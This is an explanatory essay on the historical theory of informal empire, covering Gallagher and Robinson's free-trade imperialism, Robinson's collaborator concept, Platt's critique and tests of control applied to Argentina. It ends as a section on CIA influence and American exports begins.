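# Informal empire and collaborator theory: when does indirect influence become direct rule?

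## What is informal empire, and what puzzle does the theory address?

Historians use the term "informal empire" for one state's lasting control over important policies of another state that remains legally sovereign. The weaker state keeps its own government but does what the stronger state wants on certain matters, such as tariffs or who may use its ports. Historians have applied the term mostly to nineteenth-century Britain, whose trade and naval power reached well beyond its colonies. *Informal Empire* (Attard, 2022), a history of the term, defines it more loosely as British political influence, "sometimes to the point of control", in places without formal British sovereignty. Much of the later debate concerns the difference between influence and control.

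The Cambridge historians John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson popularized the term "informal empire". In 1953 they argued that Victorian governments preferred to control territories without ruling them, and annexed them when informal means failed. Robinson later added that both formal and informal empire depended on bargains with local people who got something in return.

### The basic terms

Under formal empire, the dominant power takes sovereignty over a territory and rules it. Hong Kong, a British colony from the 1840s, is a clear example. Annexation is the legal transfer of that sovereignty, as when Britain annexed Natal, on the south-east coast of Africa, in 1843.

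The republics of the Boers, settlers of mainly Dutch descent, lay inland from Natal and are an example of informal empire. Britain did not govern them between 1852 and 1877, but Gallagher and Robinson (1953), in *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, still count them as dominated because they depended on British ports and Britain stopped them from getting their own. Britain kept the Boers out of Delagoa Bay in 1860 and 1868 and out of St Lucia Bay in 1861 and 1866. It also blocked a union of the two republics in 1860.

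A protectorate falls between these cases. The protected state keeps its own government but cedes its defence or foreign policy to another state, as the sultanate of Zanzibar did to Britain in 1890. Gallagher and Robinson point out that, at first, a protectorate that other powers recognised did not oblige the protector to police or administer the territory. International law imposed that duty after 1885, so a protectorate of the 1890s could be much closer to a colony than one of the 1870s.

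Indirect rule means governing through local rulers, usually inside a formal empire. Under the British Raj, an Indian prince taxed and judged his own subjects, but he had a British Resident at his court and could not make war or treaties on his own. The princes kept some sovereignty, so even this standard example is not a pure case of indirect rule. Indirect rule is easy to confuse with informal empire because in both, a local ruler gives the orders and a foreigner advises him.

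Hyderabad, in southern India, helps to separate the two because it was an example of each at different times. Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, in *Cooperation and Empire*, describe British diplomacy there from about 1779, when Hyderabad was still formally independent. The Nizam, its ruler, saw the first British representatives as potential clients or at best auxiliaries. The representatives had to follow Indo-Persian court forms, and he would cooperate only if they supplied troops to use against his Indian enemies. A century later a Nizam still ruled Hyderabad, but under the British crown, which claimed supreme authority over all India.

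The difference between indirect rule and informal control matters most when the arrangement goes wrong. A power that rules indirectly already claims authority over the local ruler and can discipline or replace him as an internal matter. A power with informal control has no such claim, so it has to persuade, pay, threaten or invade, and a rival may be doing the same at the same court. Moving from informal to formal empire ends a country's legal independence, whereas a shift from indirect to direct rule reorganises an empire internally. The literature does not use these terms consistently. Gallagher and Robinson themselves describe the grant of self-government to settler colonies such as Canada as a change from direct to "indirect methods", although those colonies remained British territory and had no local princes to rule through.

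### Annexation in an age of reluctance

Mid-nineteenth-century British ministers often spoke against further expansion, and historians long believed they meant it. The editors of the *Cambridge History of the British Empire* wrote in 1940 of an "obstinate reluctance" to extend imperial responsibilities anywhere except India. A much-quoted parliamentary committee argued in 1865 for giving up all but one of the British settlements in West Africa.

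Britain nevertheless kept acquiring territory. Gallagher and Robinson list New Zealand, the Gold Coast, Labuan (an island off Borneo), Natal, the Punjab, Sind and Hong Kong as places it occupied or annexed between 1841 and 1851. In the next twenty years it asserted control over Berar, Oudh, Lower Burma, Kowloon, Lagos, Basutoland and several other places, and founded new colonies in Queensland and British Columbia. The West African settlements were growing even while the committee of 1865 sat. It is hard to attribute so many acquisitions to accidents or headstrong officers.

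The reluctance to take territory continued after the great late-century expansion began. In 1888 missionaries in Nyasaland, in central Africa, wanted government help, and Lord Salisbury, then prime minister, refused because he thought Britain would risk "tremendous sacrifices for a very doubtful gain". The puzzle is why governments that said they did not want territory took so much of it, and why they kept saying so during the decades that historians call the age of imperialism.

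Two accounts of the Victorian empire were current in 1953, and neither handles this well. One came from historians such as J. R. Seeley and H. E. Egerton, whose ideas grew out of the Imperial Federation movement, a campaign to unite Britain and its settler colonies politically. They measured imperial activity by the formal empire alone, so the century seemed to divide into an anti-imperial period and an imperial one. In this account, the mid-Victorians were indifferent to empire because they believed in free trade, and a country that can trade anywhere has little reason to pay for colonies. The American historian R. L. Schuyler dated the peak of this indifference to 1861-1870.

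The other account came from critics of empire. J. A. Hobson, an English economist and radical liberal, argued in *Imperialism* (1902) that conquest served financiers and large capitalists at the expense of everyone else. Lenin, who praised Hobson, described imperialism as the final, monopoly stage of capitalism, in which the export of capital drives the division of the world. Leonard Woolf in Britain and Parker Moon in the United States spread versions of the theory in the 1920s. Its adherents dated imperialism from about 1880, when they believed foreign investment had replaced free trade as the driving force.

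The two schools were political enemies, but Gallagher and Robinson noticed that they shared a chronology, which rested on a shared way of measuring empire. Both held that the formal empire stood still or shrank while free trade flourished, then grew when free trade declined, and both inferred that the decline explained the growth. The annexations of the 1840s undermine this inference because they came in the decade when free trade triumphed; Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, the duties on imported grain, in 1846. The wars and annexations in India throughout the supposed period of indifference undermine it too.

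Gallagher and Robinson were a little hard on Lenin, who recognised that a country could be subordinate without being a colony and wrote of "semi-colonial" countries such as Persia, China and Turkey. In his British Academy memoir *John Andrew Gallagher*, Darwin (2007) counts Lenin's insistence on this point among the sources of the 1953 article. Lenin's real weakness here was his dating of imperialism, which left him with nothing useful to say about the 1840s.

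### Fay and Hancock

People compared British commerce to an empire well before the phrase "informal empire" existed. In 1846 Edward Buller, a liberal member of Parliament, argued that under free trade foreign nations would become "valuable Colonies to us" without the burden of governing them. The phrase itself came from Charles Ryle Fay, a Cambridge economic historian. Some historians date it to a chapter he published in 1940, which Gallagher and Robinson cite, but Attard traces it to lectures Fay gave at Oxford in 1933.

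In 1932, during the Depression, Britain put duties on imports and then agreed at a conference in Ottawa on preferences for trade within the empire. Argentina had built its economy on British capital and British customers, but it was outside the preferences. Fay summed up the choice facing British policy as "Canada or the Argentine: formal empire or informal empire". He used "informal empire" to mean regions where British enterprise had a near monopoly. He thought this was not, strictly speaking, an empire, and that it need not involve exploitation.

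Keith Hancock, an Australian historian, took up the idea in his *Survey of British Commonwealth Affairs*, whose second volume appeared in two parts in 1940 and 1942. He described British expansion as moving frontiers of settlement, trade and investment that were not necessarily connected to the frontiers of political rule. He therefore called economic empire "only empire by metaphor". He preferred Adam Smith's image of a great commercial republic of merchants because it suggested exchange between equals.

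Fay and Hancock both saw British power as a support for trade. Fay credited the Royal Navy and Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary readiest to use it, and Hancock called the navy the guardian of the commercial republic's peace. But neither concluded that Argentina or any other trading partner was politically subordinate to Britain, and in that sense the informal empire they described was economic rather than political.

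Hancock also observed that if rule always followed trade, most of the world would have come under British rule in the nineteenth century, instead of only a quarter of it. He asked whether some logic determined when rule followed trade and when it did not, but he did not try to answer. Gallagher and Robinson set out to provide such a logic, and to do so they gave up the premise that informal empire was non-political.

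### The authors and their texts

John Gallagher (1919–1980), the son of a railway checker, grew up in Birkenhead and went to Cambridge on a scholarship. He fought with the Royal Tank Regiment in North Africa, Italy and Greece. His 1948 fellowship dissertation was about British traders in West Africa, and Darwin sees the beginnings of the later theory in its emphasis on home governments that would act only in a crisis. Ronald Robinson (1920–1999), from Battersea in south London, flew with RAF Coastal Command and then spent two years as a researcher in the Colonial Office, where, according to The Independent's *Obituary*, he gained an early and sceptical understanding of how governments make decisions. At Cambridge the two men taught a new course on the expansion of Europe, and each later held the Beit chair in Commonwealth history at Oxford.

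Robinson later recalled that he and Gallagher were young socialists who disliked the complacency of the older Oxford historians of the Commonwealth but were also dissatisfied with the standard denunciations of empire. He recalled too that they were watching the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Western Europe after 1945, and wondering whether Europe was about to become a dependency itself.

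The theory grew over four decades, in these texts:

- 1953: "The Imperialism of Free Trade", fifteen pages in the *Economic History Review*, in which Gallagher and Robinson joined formal and informal empire in a single account of British expansion.
- 1961: *Africa and the Victorians*, written with the help of Alice Denny, Robinson's wife. Here they applied the idea to the partition of Africa and added two concepts: the local crisis that draws an empire in, and the "official mind", the stock of shared assumptions from which London made its decisions.
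- 1962: Robinson and Gallagher, in *The Partition of Africa*, extended the thesis from Britain to the other European powers and gave more weight to African causes.
- 1972: "Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism", Robinson's essay on collaboration, which he had first given at an Oxford seminar in 1969.
- 1986: "The Excentric Idea of Imperialism, with or without Empire". Robinson now located the causes of empire in the relation between Europe and the host society, and borrowed some of the language of dependency theory, according to which trade and investment can keep poorer economies subordinate.
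- 1994: Louis and Robinson (1994), in *The Imperialism of Decolonization*, carried the idea past the end of colonial rule. As *The colonial and postcolonial state* summarises their argument, the United States pursued informal empire after decolonization, particularly in collaboration with Britain.

The main subject of these works shifted from British policy in 1953 to the people on whom British policy depended by 1972. Some of the disagreement about "Gallagher and Robinson" comes from this shift, as Attard notes, since a reader may be thinking of the two men together or of Robinson alone.

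### The word "collaborator"

Robinson's collaborator is a local person or group that serves the dominant power's purposes in return for something. The term covered sheep farmers in Australia as well as Indian princes, since he called the white colonist "the ideal, prefabricated collaborator". Robinson intended no blame by the word, but Darwin thinks it was perhaps an odd choice so soon after the Nazi occupation of Europe.

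Bührer and colleagues argue that an English speaker may hear "collaboration" as a neutral word, but a French or German reader cannot, and that nationalist historians in former colonies have used it more or less openly as a charge of treason. The charge is often anachronistic, since an eighteenth-century clerk of the East India Company could hardly betray an Indian nation that did not yet exist. The word also implies that everyone had to choose between collaboration and resistance.

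A replacement has been hard to find. "Intermediary" fits interpreters and brokers but leaves out many others who took part. The historian Colin Newbury proposed "patrons" and "clients", which Bührer and colleagues consider suitable only for unequal, pre-modern relationships. They settle on "cooperation" for most purposes but admit that it sounds friendly and can hide force. Imperial agents often used coercion to get signed evidence of consent, which they wanted to show to rivals and to their own governments.

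Even these critics keep the word "collaboration" for people who helped an empire while knowing the harm it did, because they think "cooperation" is too mild for them. Ghulam Husain Khan, for example, came from a family that had served the Mughal and Bengal governments, and he offered his services to the British in the 1770s. He did this even as he described how the East India Company's officials were draining Bengal of its wealth, and he was convinced that they would never learn its customs.

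Robinson's usage has the advantage of separating what somebody did for an empire from how we should judge them for it. In this usage, a collaborator is anyone who delivered something to the empire and received something in return. How free that person was to refuse remains an open question in each case.

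## How did Gallagher and Robinson explain expansion in an age of free trade?

Gallagher and Robinson argued in their 1953 article that Britain still needed empire in an age of free trade, because opening foreign markets and keeping them open often took political pressure. British governments preferred the cheapest form of pressure that would work in a given region, so informal control and annexation were two methods of the same policy. Collaborators play only a small part in the article, which is mostly about British policy.

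### Expansion comes first

Gallagher and Robinson start from British society rather than the British state. Industrialisation sent goods, money and people overseas throughout the nineteenth century, mostly to places that Britain did not rule. Over twenty million people emigrated from the British Isles between 1812 and 1914, and nearly 70 per cent of them went outside the empire. British credit abroad had reached £1,187 million by 1880, with no more than one-sixth of it in the formal empire. Even in 1913, when foreign investment stood at £3,975 million, the empire held less than half. The empire did not buy much more than a third of Britain's exports in any year of the century. Gallagher and Robinson concluded that whether a region was formally British was "a secondary consideration" for the expanding economy.

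These figures are strong evidence against measuring British expansion by the colonies alone. They are weaker evidence for the size of an informal empire, because much of the money went to countries that nobody thinks Britain controlled. Darwin's *Widening The Gap* cites Irving Stone's calculations that Europe was the main destination for British investment in 1865 and that North America had overtaken it by the mid-1870s. Latin America fits Gallagher and Robinson's idea of informal empire better. By 1913 British investors had put £999 million into the region, over a quarter of their total investment abroad, and had concentrated it in independent countries such as Argentina and Brazil.

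### How much power does trade need?

Gallagher and Robinson tentatively defined imperialism as "a sufficient political function" of the process by which Britain's growing economy absorbed new regions. The most natural reading of this awkward phrase is that imperialism is whatever political action is enough to bring a region into the British economy, which might be a commercial treaty in one place and a conquest in another.

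Gallagher and Robinson qualified their definition of imperialism in two ways. First, Britain sometimes used power in places of little economic value to protect places that had more. Second, economic expansion did not always require imperialism, since much depended on how a region governed itself and on the state of world politics. British business turned the cotton-growing American South into what they call a colonial economy, yet Britain never controlled the government in Washington. Darwin misquotes the definition as a "necessary political function", which loses the second qualification.

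The next premise is that Britain would use its power only where the local political system failed to provide satisfactory conditions for British trade or strategy and the region was weak enough to coerce. The United States was too strong, so Britain could not stop its industrial regions from campaigning successfully for tariffs, against the wishes of Americans who depended on British trade. Russia also refused free trade, although its grain was very useful to Britain. The British could not force Russia to accept it, so they tried to develop grain supplies in the Ottoman Empire, whose government they could push into a liberal trade policy.

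If Gallagher and Robinson were right, intervention should become rarer as it succeeds. Once a country depended on foreign trade, the people who prospered from that trade usually defended it in local politics, so British diplomats had less to do. Gallagher and Robinson explained Britain's quiet relations with Argentina and Brazil this way, and saw the grant of self-government to successful settler colonies as a parallel development. Britain still intervened in weaker states, for example on behalf of bondholders in Guatemala and Colombia in the 1870s and in Mexico and Honduras between 1910 and 1914.

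Gallagher and Robinson thought this willingness to stop once trade was secure distinguished the Victorians from the mercantilists of earlier centuries, who had used political possession to gain monopolies. India was a large exception. There the mid-Victorian state ran monopolies in salt and opium, manipulated tariffs to help British exports and guaranteed investors a return on the railways. In the same years, it relied on treaties and loans in Latin America. Because regions needed different kinds of control at the same time, Gallagher and Robinson saw little point in matching phases of imperialism to phases of the British economy.

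### Six conditions, applied to Brazil

Gallagher and Robinson argued that the form of control varied with six conditions. Their discussion of Brazil covers most of them, though they did not work through all six for any single country.

1. The economic value of the territory. Brazil was one of the countries where British investors concentrated their Latin American money.
2. The strength of its political structure. During the Napoleonic Wars the British navy carried the Portuguese royal family to Brazil, which gave the country a working central government. It remained a monarchy until 1889.
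3. The readiness of its rulers to collaborate with British commercial or strategic purposes. In 1810 the exiled court, which owed its escape to Britain, signed a treaty under which British imports paid lower duties than Portuguese ones. Later governments offered British railway companies generous concessions but resented British attempts to bully them into abolishing slavery.
4. The ability of the society to undergo economic change without external control. After 1856 British companies built, financed and ran Brazilian railways, and the country joined the world economy without a British administration.
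5. The extent to which politics at home and abroad permitted British intervention. Humanitarian campaigners in England pressed the quarrel over slavery, and Gallagher and Robinson thought that this reduced Britain's political influence in Brazil even while its economic position was dominant.
6. How far European rivals allowed Britain a free hand. Rivals were a minor problem once the United States could enforce the Monroe doctrine, its warning to European powers against intervening in the Americas, though the doctrine made British intervention harder too.

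Most of these conditions favoured informal methods, and Britain did not try to annex the country. But Gallagher and Robinson neither rank the six conditions nor explain how they trade off against each other, so a historian can use them to account for almost any outcome after the event. High economic value, for example, might justify the expense of ruling a country, as it did in India, or create a class of prosperous local exporters who make rule unnecessary, as in Brazil.

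A reader could also accept everything in the list and still deny that Britain controlled Brazil. D. C. M. Platt, a historian of Latin America, later attacked the article's treatment of Argentina on much the same ground.

### Why informal control gave way to rule

Gallagher and Robinson summed up the policy of the free-trade empire as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary", in place of the often-used "trade not rule". The most common informal technique was a treaty of free trade and friendship, which Britain negotiated with a weaker state or imposed on it, as with Persia in 1836 and 1857, Turkey in 1838 and 1861, and Japan in 1858. Gallagher and Robinson argued that late-Victorian ministers followed the same principle as their predecessors but found more often that informal methods did not give enough security.

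The best evidence for this continuity is that ministers in the 1880s tried to avoid governing Africa, which suggests that they did not want land for its own sake. They recognised other countries' territorial claims in exchange for guarantees of free trade, as in the agreements with Portugal in 1884, over the Congo in 1885 and with Germany over East Africa in 1886. Foreign governments then paid to rule these regions, while British merchants could continue to trade there. Between 1881 and 1889 ministers also chartered private companies to administer new territories at their own expense. Gallagher and Robinson called all this "imperialism on the cheap".

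Gallagher and Robinson gave two reasons why cheap, informal methods eventually failed. One was competition from other European powers. British merchants had traded on many tropical coasts without a colony there, because no other power had claimed the territory. When France or Germany threatened to annex such a region, influence over its rulers gave British trade much less protection.

The other reason was the weakness of local institutions. Informal control needs a local government that can keep order and keep its agreements. Gallagher and Robinson thought that tropical Africa had comparatively few large, strong states. Other non-European regions had such states, but the trade, loans and political demands that came with British expansion disrupted them so much that they tended to "wear out and even collapse with use".

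The article offers support for treating either cause as the main one. In one passage, Gallagher and Robinson argue that informal techniques were less often sufficient late in the century because the foreign challenge had grown. A page later, they attribute the change "in many cases" to worn-out institutions. In their sentence on tropical Africa, they name both rivals and the lack of strong states without ranking them.

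Foreign rivalry and the breakdown of local institutions would produce different patterns of annexation. If rivalry is the cause, a power without competitors could control weaker states informally for as long as it liked, and annexations should cluster where a competitor appears, even if the local ruler is still firmly in charge. If institutional breakdown is the cause, informal control gradually destroys the government it depends on, and annexation should follow the heaviest foreign pressure, whether or not a rival is nearby. Egypt, the article's main example, cannot settle the question because both causes were present. Britain occupied it in 1882 after a revolt had broken the government's authority, but British ministers were also anxious that France might get there first.

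Gallagher and Robinson treated wearing out as a problem of "totally non-European areas", which they contrasted with Canada and Latin America, where strong governments grew up among people of European descent. Their evidence does not fit this contrast very well. They wrote that British expansion in Argentina helped to wreck the constitution and bring on a civil war, so a society of European settlers could evidently break down under the same pressures. Argentina later recovered as an independent state, which suggests that breakdown did not have to end in annexation.

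### What *Africa and the Victorians* changed

Lord Salisbury, who had overseen much of Britain's expansion in Africa, told an audience in Glasgow in 1891 that he did "not exactly know the cause of this sudden revolution". Magnus quoted the remark in *Why Africa was Grabbed*, a 1961 review of the newly published *Africa and the Victorians*.

The 1953 theory could not easily explain why Britain annexed so much of tropical Africa. It held that Britain annexed territory only to protect valuable interests, and Britain had few in the region. Gallagher and Robinson had themselves dismissed it as marginal, a place Europeans reached after taking everything better. In the book, they argued that ministers took African territory mainly to protect the sea routes to India, through the Suez Canal and around the Cape.

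The 1953 article already allowed for annexations of this kind, and described British ministers giving up tropical claims "as pawns in the higher game" of defending Egypt and India. The book made this strategic motive the main explanation for Britain's part in the partition. Cain (1980) describes the book as an attempt to discredit the view that economic change in Europe played any important part in the partition. According to Attard, readers have since tended to forget that the original article was about economic imperialism, and the later book's emphasis may be one reason.

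India was worth this much trouble partly because of its army. Magnus points out that Indian taxpayers paid the whole cost of the British occupation and that half the British army was permanently stationed there. Ministers could use this power in Asia with fewer of the limits that voters and Parliament placed on them at home. Before 1880 they had little interest in the African interior, and they protected the routes to India without taking much territory, through influence and cooperation with other powers in North Africa and control of the coasts in the south.

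#### The official mind

Gallagher and Robinson looked for ministers' motives in their private letters and the minutes they exchanged with officials, and largely disregarded their public speeches. They used these papers to reconstruct the official mind. Darwin's memoir *John Andrew Gallagher* describes how each generation of officials passed on its assumptions and its lessons from past policy to the next. People who shared this outlook valued commerce chiefly for what it added to British power.

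The idea helps explain why Britain would claim poor land in one part of Africa and abandon better prospects in another. In 1884, for instance, Foreign Office officials thought Britain's exposed position in Egypt made it unwise to compete for West Africa. They proposed to secure freedom of trade there, leave the territory to other countries, and seek compensation on the east coast, which they considered more important to India. A Liverpool merchant who traded in West African palm oil would have made the opposite choice.

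But Darwin doubts that anyone in London was calculating this carefully, because British policy changed direction so often. In South Africa Britain advanced and withdrew between 1842 and 1854, then did the same more abruptly between 1877 and 1881. Officials discussed abandoning the Gold Coast in 1865 and fought a war there within a decade. Local agents had their own purposes too. The East India Company, which governed India until 1858, should have been an ideal instrument for opening a market, yet between 1834 and 1848 it spent only about 0.5 per cent of its revenue on improvements such as transport. Its officers were more interested in security and conquest.

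Darwin's examples are a serious problem for the claim that ministers chose the best means of control in each region. They are less of a problem for the weaker claim that ministers generally disliked paying for colonies and put up with them when they thought they had to. Magnus admired the book but suspected that many of the elderly ministers who took these decisions acted out of a schoolboy's love of adventure, though he admitted this was only a personal impression.

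#### From Constantinople to the Nile

The book's account of the partition begins with an informal policy that failed. Egypt belonged to the Ottoman Empire, and between 1838 and 1841 Palmerston had forced both the sultan and the pasha of Egypt to open their markets. In passages that The Victorian Web reproduces, Gallagher and Robinson write that he expected trade to fill the sultan's treasury and pay for a stronger army, and British advisers to bring in liberal reforms. Merchants and peasants would prosper, and the classes that identified with Britain would come to power and keep up the partnership.

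British merchants came to dominate Turkish and Egyptian trade, but the rest of the plan failed. Conservative Muslims and Russian diplomats blocked reform, and the sultan borrowed heavily in London and Paris. He raised land taxes to meet his debts, which helped provoke revolts in Bosnia and Herzegovina, and by 1876 his government was bankrupt. Gallagher and Robinson wrote that the danger of a general Ottoman collapse did more than any other cause to set off the partition of Africa.

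Egypt had gone through its own version of this crisis by 1882, and the turning point came that year when Britain occupied the country. A political upheaval in Paris kept France out of the invasion. The British then found that they could not leave, and the French, who resented their staying, began to compete with them across Africa. Other powers joined in. Britain was now responsible for Egypt, so its ministers tried to keep rivals out of the rest of the Nile valley, extending British control as far as Uganda while giving up claims elsewhere. Gallagher and Robinson mischievously called the partition a gigantic footnote to the conquest of India. They concluded that the scramble for tropical Africa was "driven by the persistent crisis in Egypt" from start to finish.

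Gold caused a separate crisis in southern Africa. It made the Transvaal, one of the two Boer republics, rich enough to threaten Britain's hold on the Cape Colony and, with it, the other sea route to India. British attempts to pressure the republic into a union under the crown led to the war of 1899–1902. Here the threat came from a local state that was growing stronger, almost the opposite of an institution weakening.

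The book therefore uses the two causes from 1953 to explain different cases. The British moved into Egypt because its government had collapsed under foreign pressure. They moved into Uganda and the rest of the upper Nile mainly because rivals might do so first, and the condition of the local states was secondary. This changes the theory substantially, because in 1953 Gallagher and Robinson had written that the question of formal empire arose only "when and where" informal means had failed. In the 1961 account, a failure in Cairo could lead to an annexation two thousand miles away, where Britain had hardly tried informal control.

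The link between Cairo and Uganda is also the hardest part of the argument to document, and *The Scramble for East Africa*, a later reexamination of British motives, disputes it for that reason. The sequence of events supports Gallagher and Robinson better. If planters and traders had demanded the new colonies, we would expect them to have been there before diplomats drew the borders, but Magnus reports that in most cases they arrived afterwards. The following year Robinson and Gallagher concluded that imperialism was an effect of the partition, not its cause. Ministers had justified the new territories to the public by promising African progress, and after 1900 their successors had to find a way to keep those promises.

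## How can informal control be told apart from ordinary influence?

Any country that trades or borrows abroad has to take some account of what foreigners want. If every such unequal relationship counts as informal empire, no evidence could show that Britain lacked one, and the theory explains nothing. The 1953 article raises this problem because it treats a commercial treaty and a conquest as two means to the same end. Besseghini (2025), in *El teórico, el artista y las flores de papel*, a history of the dispute over Latin America, asks whether such a treaty amounts to an empire or is only commercial diplomacy. Martin Lynn, who studied British influence in West Africa, thought the difficulty was "less empirical than conceptual" (quoted in Attard). Historians can agree on what Britain lent and where it sent gunboats and still disagree about whether it was in control.

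### Platt's objections

D. C. M. Platt, who taught Latin American history at Oxford, began his attack on Gallagher and Robinson in 1968 with an article subtitled "Some Reservations". Platt argued that mid-Victorian ministers took a much narrower view of government's responsibilities than Gallagher and Robinson had supposed. He thought ministers wanted what contemporaries called "a fair field and no favour", rather than paramountcy. They asked foreign governments to treat British merchants as well as anybody else's, and then mostly left the merchants to compete.

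Platt published further objections in 1973, and he argued there and later that much of the supposed informal empire was commercially unimportant. Most of Spanish America drifted to the edge of the world economy after independence, and until about 1860 it bought little from Britain compared with the United States. Platt (1980), in *Dependency in Nineteenth-Century Latin America*, gives export figures for the later period too. Latin America took £17.2 million of Britain's £223.1 million of exports in 1880, and £53.0 million of £525.3 million in 1913, so its share rose from about 8 to 10 per cent. Without Argentina and Brazil, the share was under 4 per cent in both years. (The 1913 totals include some re-exports, so the comparison is slightly loose.)

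Platt also doubted the investment figures used to support the case for informal empire. London was an international market, and according to a stock exchange yearbook of 1875, foreigners owned nearly half the securities known there. Capital that historians count as British was therefore often foreign. He did not accept that early loans to the region were extortionate. Mexico's loan of 1824 carried 5 per cent interest, but investors paid only £58 for each £100 of debt, so the real rate was about 8.6 per cent, which was expensive but within the market rates of the time.

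Platt was open about his political reasons for this campaign. Besseghini explains that he was writing during the Cold War and thought talk of informal imperialism in Latin America helped Fidel Castro's cause. She still thinks his doubts were justified, although she also thinks Gallagher and Robinson had identified a real problem.

His point about equal treatment is weaker than it looks. Britain was the cheapest producer of many manufactured goods in the 1840s, so it stood to gain most from opening a market to everybody. And if Britain forces a government to accept low tariffs, that government has lost control of its tariffs, even if the same rates apply to French goods. The trade figures have a similar weakness, because they measure only how much a region mattered to Britain. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large country gains power over a small one when an interruption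 of their trade would hurt the small one far more. A country could take 1 per cent of Britain's exports and still depend on Britain to buy most of its own.

Platt's argument is stronger against the claim that ministers were always willing to intervene. Attard reports that Darwin came to describe informal empire as the most influence that Victorian governments could exert in certain places, "rather than the most they wanted to". This is hard to reconcile with Platt's view that ministers did not want much influence. It also fits poorly with Gallagher and Robinson's view that governments chose the cheapest of several methods, since a government that settles for the little power it has is not making that choice.

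Both sides relied heavily on officials' correspondence with each other, which is better evidence of intentions than of effects. The Marxist historian Victor Kiernan complained that Gallagher and Robinson would not convict capitalism without a signed confession, endorsed by three ministers of the Crown. Ministers could sincerely want no more than fair treatment and still leave another government with no choice about its tariffs. To decide whether Britain controlled a country, historians have to look at what happened there.

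### Three tests of control

Michael Doyle, an American political scientist, defined empire in *Empires* (1986) as a relationship in which one state controls the "effective political sovereignty" of another society. Effective sovereignty lies with whoever actually makes the decisions, whatever the law says. Doyle required control over both internal and external policy. He called control over foreign policy alone hegemony, as with ancient Sparta and its allies. His test excludes most cases of mere influence, but it is hard to apply to a country that has lost control of its tariffs and otherwise governs itself.

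Jürgen Osterhammel, a German historian of China, took a different approach in an essay published the same year, describing an ideal type, a pure case against which historians can measure real ones. In this case, the dominant power avoids direct rule but can veto domestic policies that threaten its interests. It sets the broad direction of the host society's foreign policy, and it either keeps forces there or has influence over the local army. Its citizens own large businesses, its banks have substantial control over public finances, and local rulers or merchants collaborate with it.

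Historians can check each of these features separately, which is much more useful than arguing about the word "empire". The veto is the most informative feature because ordinary commerce does not produce it. British investors also owned a great deal of the nineteenth-century United States, but nobody thinks London could veto an American tariff.

In the passage Attard quotes, Colin Newbury distinguishes influence by its source, separating "government backing for economic influence" from the influence that trade and investment create without any government's help. A consul who threatens a blockade over a tariff is an example of government backing. If a finance minister keeps the tariff low because he needs to borrow in London next year, the influence comes from the market.

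Newbury's distinction matters because many of the people in the supposed empire in Latin America were not working for Britain in any useful sense. Reeder (2023), in an essay also called *Informal Empire*, compares the system to "emergence", in which many individuals produce a pattern that none of them intends or controls. On this view, the combined effect of loans, contracts and land purchases could be imperial even though no single banker or farmer was an imperialist. She admits that it seems odd to call the result an empire, and some scholars prefer "sphere of influence" or "dependency". Another difficulty is practical, since a crowd of investors, unlike a state, can withhold something until a government gives way only if someone organises them.

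### Argentina

Argentina is the hardest case because observers who knew it well thought it belonged to Britain. In 1929 the British ambassador, Sir Malcolm Robertson, wrote that Argentina "must be regarded as an essential part of the British Empire", though he thought saying so openly would be tactless. Attard also cites a German economist who said in 1906 that Argentina could almost be called an English commercial colony.

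Britain's direct use of power there had gone badly. From 1845 Britain and France blockaded Buenos Aires, partly to open the country's rivers to foreign shipping. The dictator Juan Manuel de Rosas held out, and in 1849 Britain signed a settlement that recognised the Paraná as an internal Argentine waterway. The great growth of British business came later, under governments that wanted it. Attard concludes that local leaders welcomed trade and investment of their own accord, so an imperialism of free trade had no barriers to break down.

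The Baring crisis of 1890 came closer to a test, because Argentina and its British creditors now wanted different things. Baring Brothers, a London bank, held Argentine securities that it could not sell, and it nearly failed when Argentina could not meet its debts. The Bank of England organised its rescue. Some people in the City also wanted the British government to put Argentina's finances in order, but Lord Salisbury publicly refused in 1891. A committee of bankers under Lord Rothschild arranged a new loan secured on Argentine customs revenue, and two years later Argentina won several years of reduced interest payments.

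Argentina kept its effective sovereignty in this episode, so it fails Doyle's test for informal empire. It partly fits Osterhammel's list, because bankers had a hold on its public finance and British business there was large. But Britain had no military influence, since it kept no forces there and the Argentine army later hired German instructors. Argentina's foreign policy is further evidence against informal empire, since it stayed neutral in 1914, while Canada was automatically at war when Britain was. By Newbury's distinction, nearly all the pressure in 1890 came from the market, and the British state had declined a request to add its own.

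A. G. Hopkins, a historian of the British Empire, reached a different conclusion by considering a different kind of power. He and P. J. Cain borrowed a distinction from Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy. Relational power is the ability to make someone do what they otherwise would not, and structural power is the ability to set the rules within which everyone has to choose. Britain might never have given Argentina an order, but a country that depended on foreign loans had to follow the rules of sound finance as London understood them. This argument explains Argentine behaviour quite well, but the same rules bound every borrower in London, including American railway companies, so it cannot distinguish informal empire from the ordinary position of a debtor.

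The Roca–Runciman pact of 1933 is better evidence for control. The Ottawa preferences had put Argentine beef exporters at a disadvantage in Britain, and the exporters had no comparable market elsewhere. In the pact, Britain promised, with some exceptions, not to cut imports of chilled beef below the level of 1931–32. In return, Argentina reduced or froze duties on many British goods and kept coal duty-free. It also reserved the sterling it earned in Britain largely for payments to Britain, promised British companies "benevolent treatment", and left foreign meat-packers with 85 per cent of the beef quota.

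This time one government was bargaining with another, so the pact fits Newbury's narrower, political sense of influence. It also extended to domestic policy, including which firms could export meat. But Britain got its way by threatening to buy less beef, which a customer is normally free to do. Whether the threat amounted to control depends on how much harm refusal would have done, and it would have ruined the cattle ranchers who dominated Argentine politics. Britain seems to have had something close to a veto over Argentine trade and exchange policy for part of the 1930s. That does not establish Robertson's larger claim or an informal empire stretching back to the 1820s.

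Most specialists have been sceptical that Britain informally controlled Argentina. H. S. Ferns wrote of an informal empire there in 1953, but in Fay's non-political sense. In 1960 his verdict was "Not Guilty", because he took imperialism to mean control through political power. Andrew Thompson concluded in 1992 that the informal empire in Argentina was "in essence a myth", but conceded in 2008 that the idea was "still worth debating". Attard rightly presents this as a softening, though Thompson was defending the usefulness of the concept and not accepting that Britain had controlled Argentina.

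### The CIA and American exports

A government that obeys will often behave in the same way as one that agrees, a problem that the Argentine evidence leaves open and that more documents may not solve. Berger, Easterly and colleagues (2013), in *Commercial Imperialism*, tried to address it statistically by comparing the same countries in years when the United States had unusual influence over their leaders and in years when it did not.

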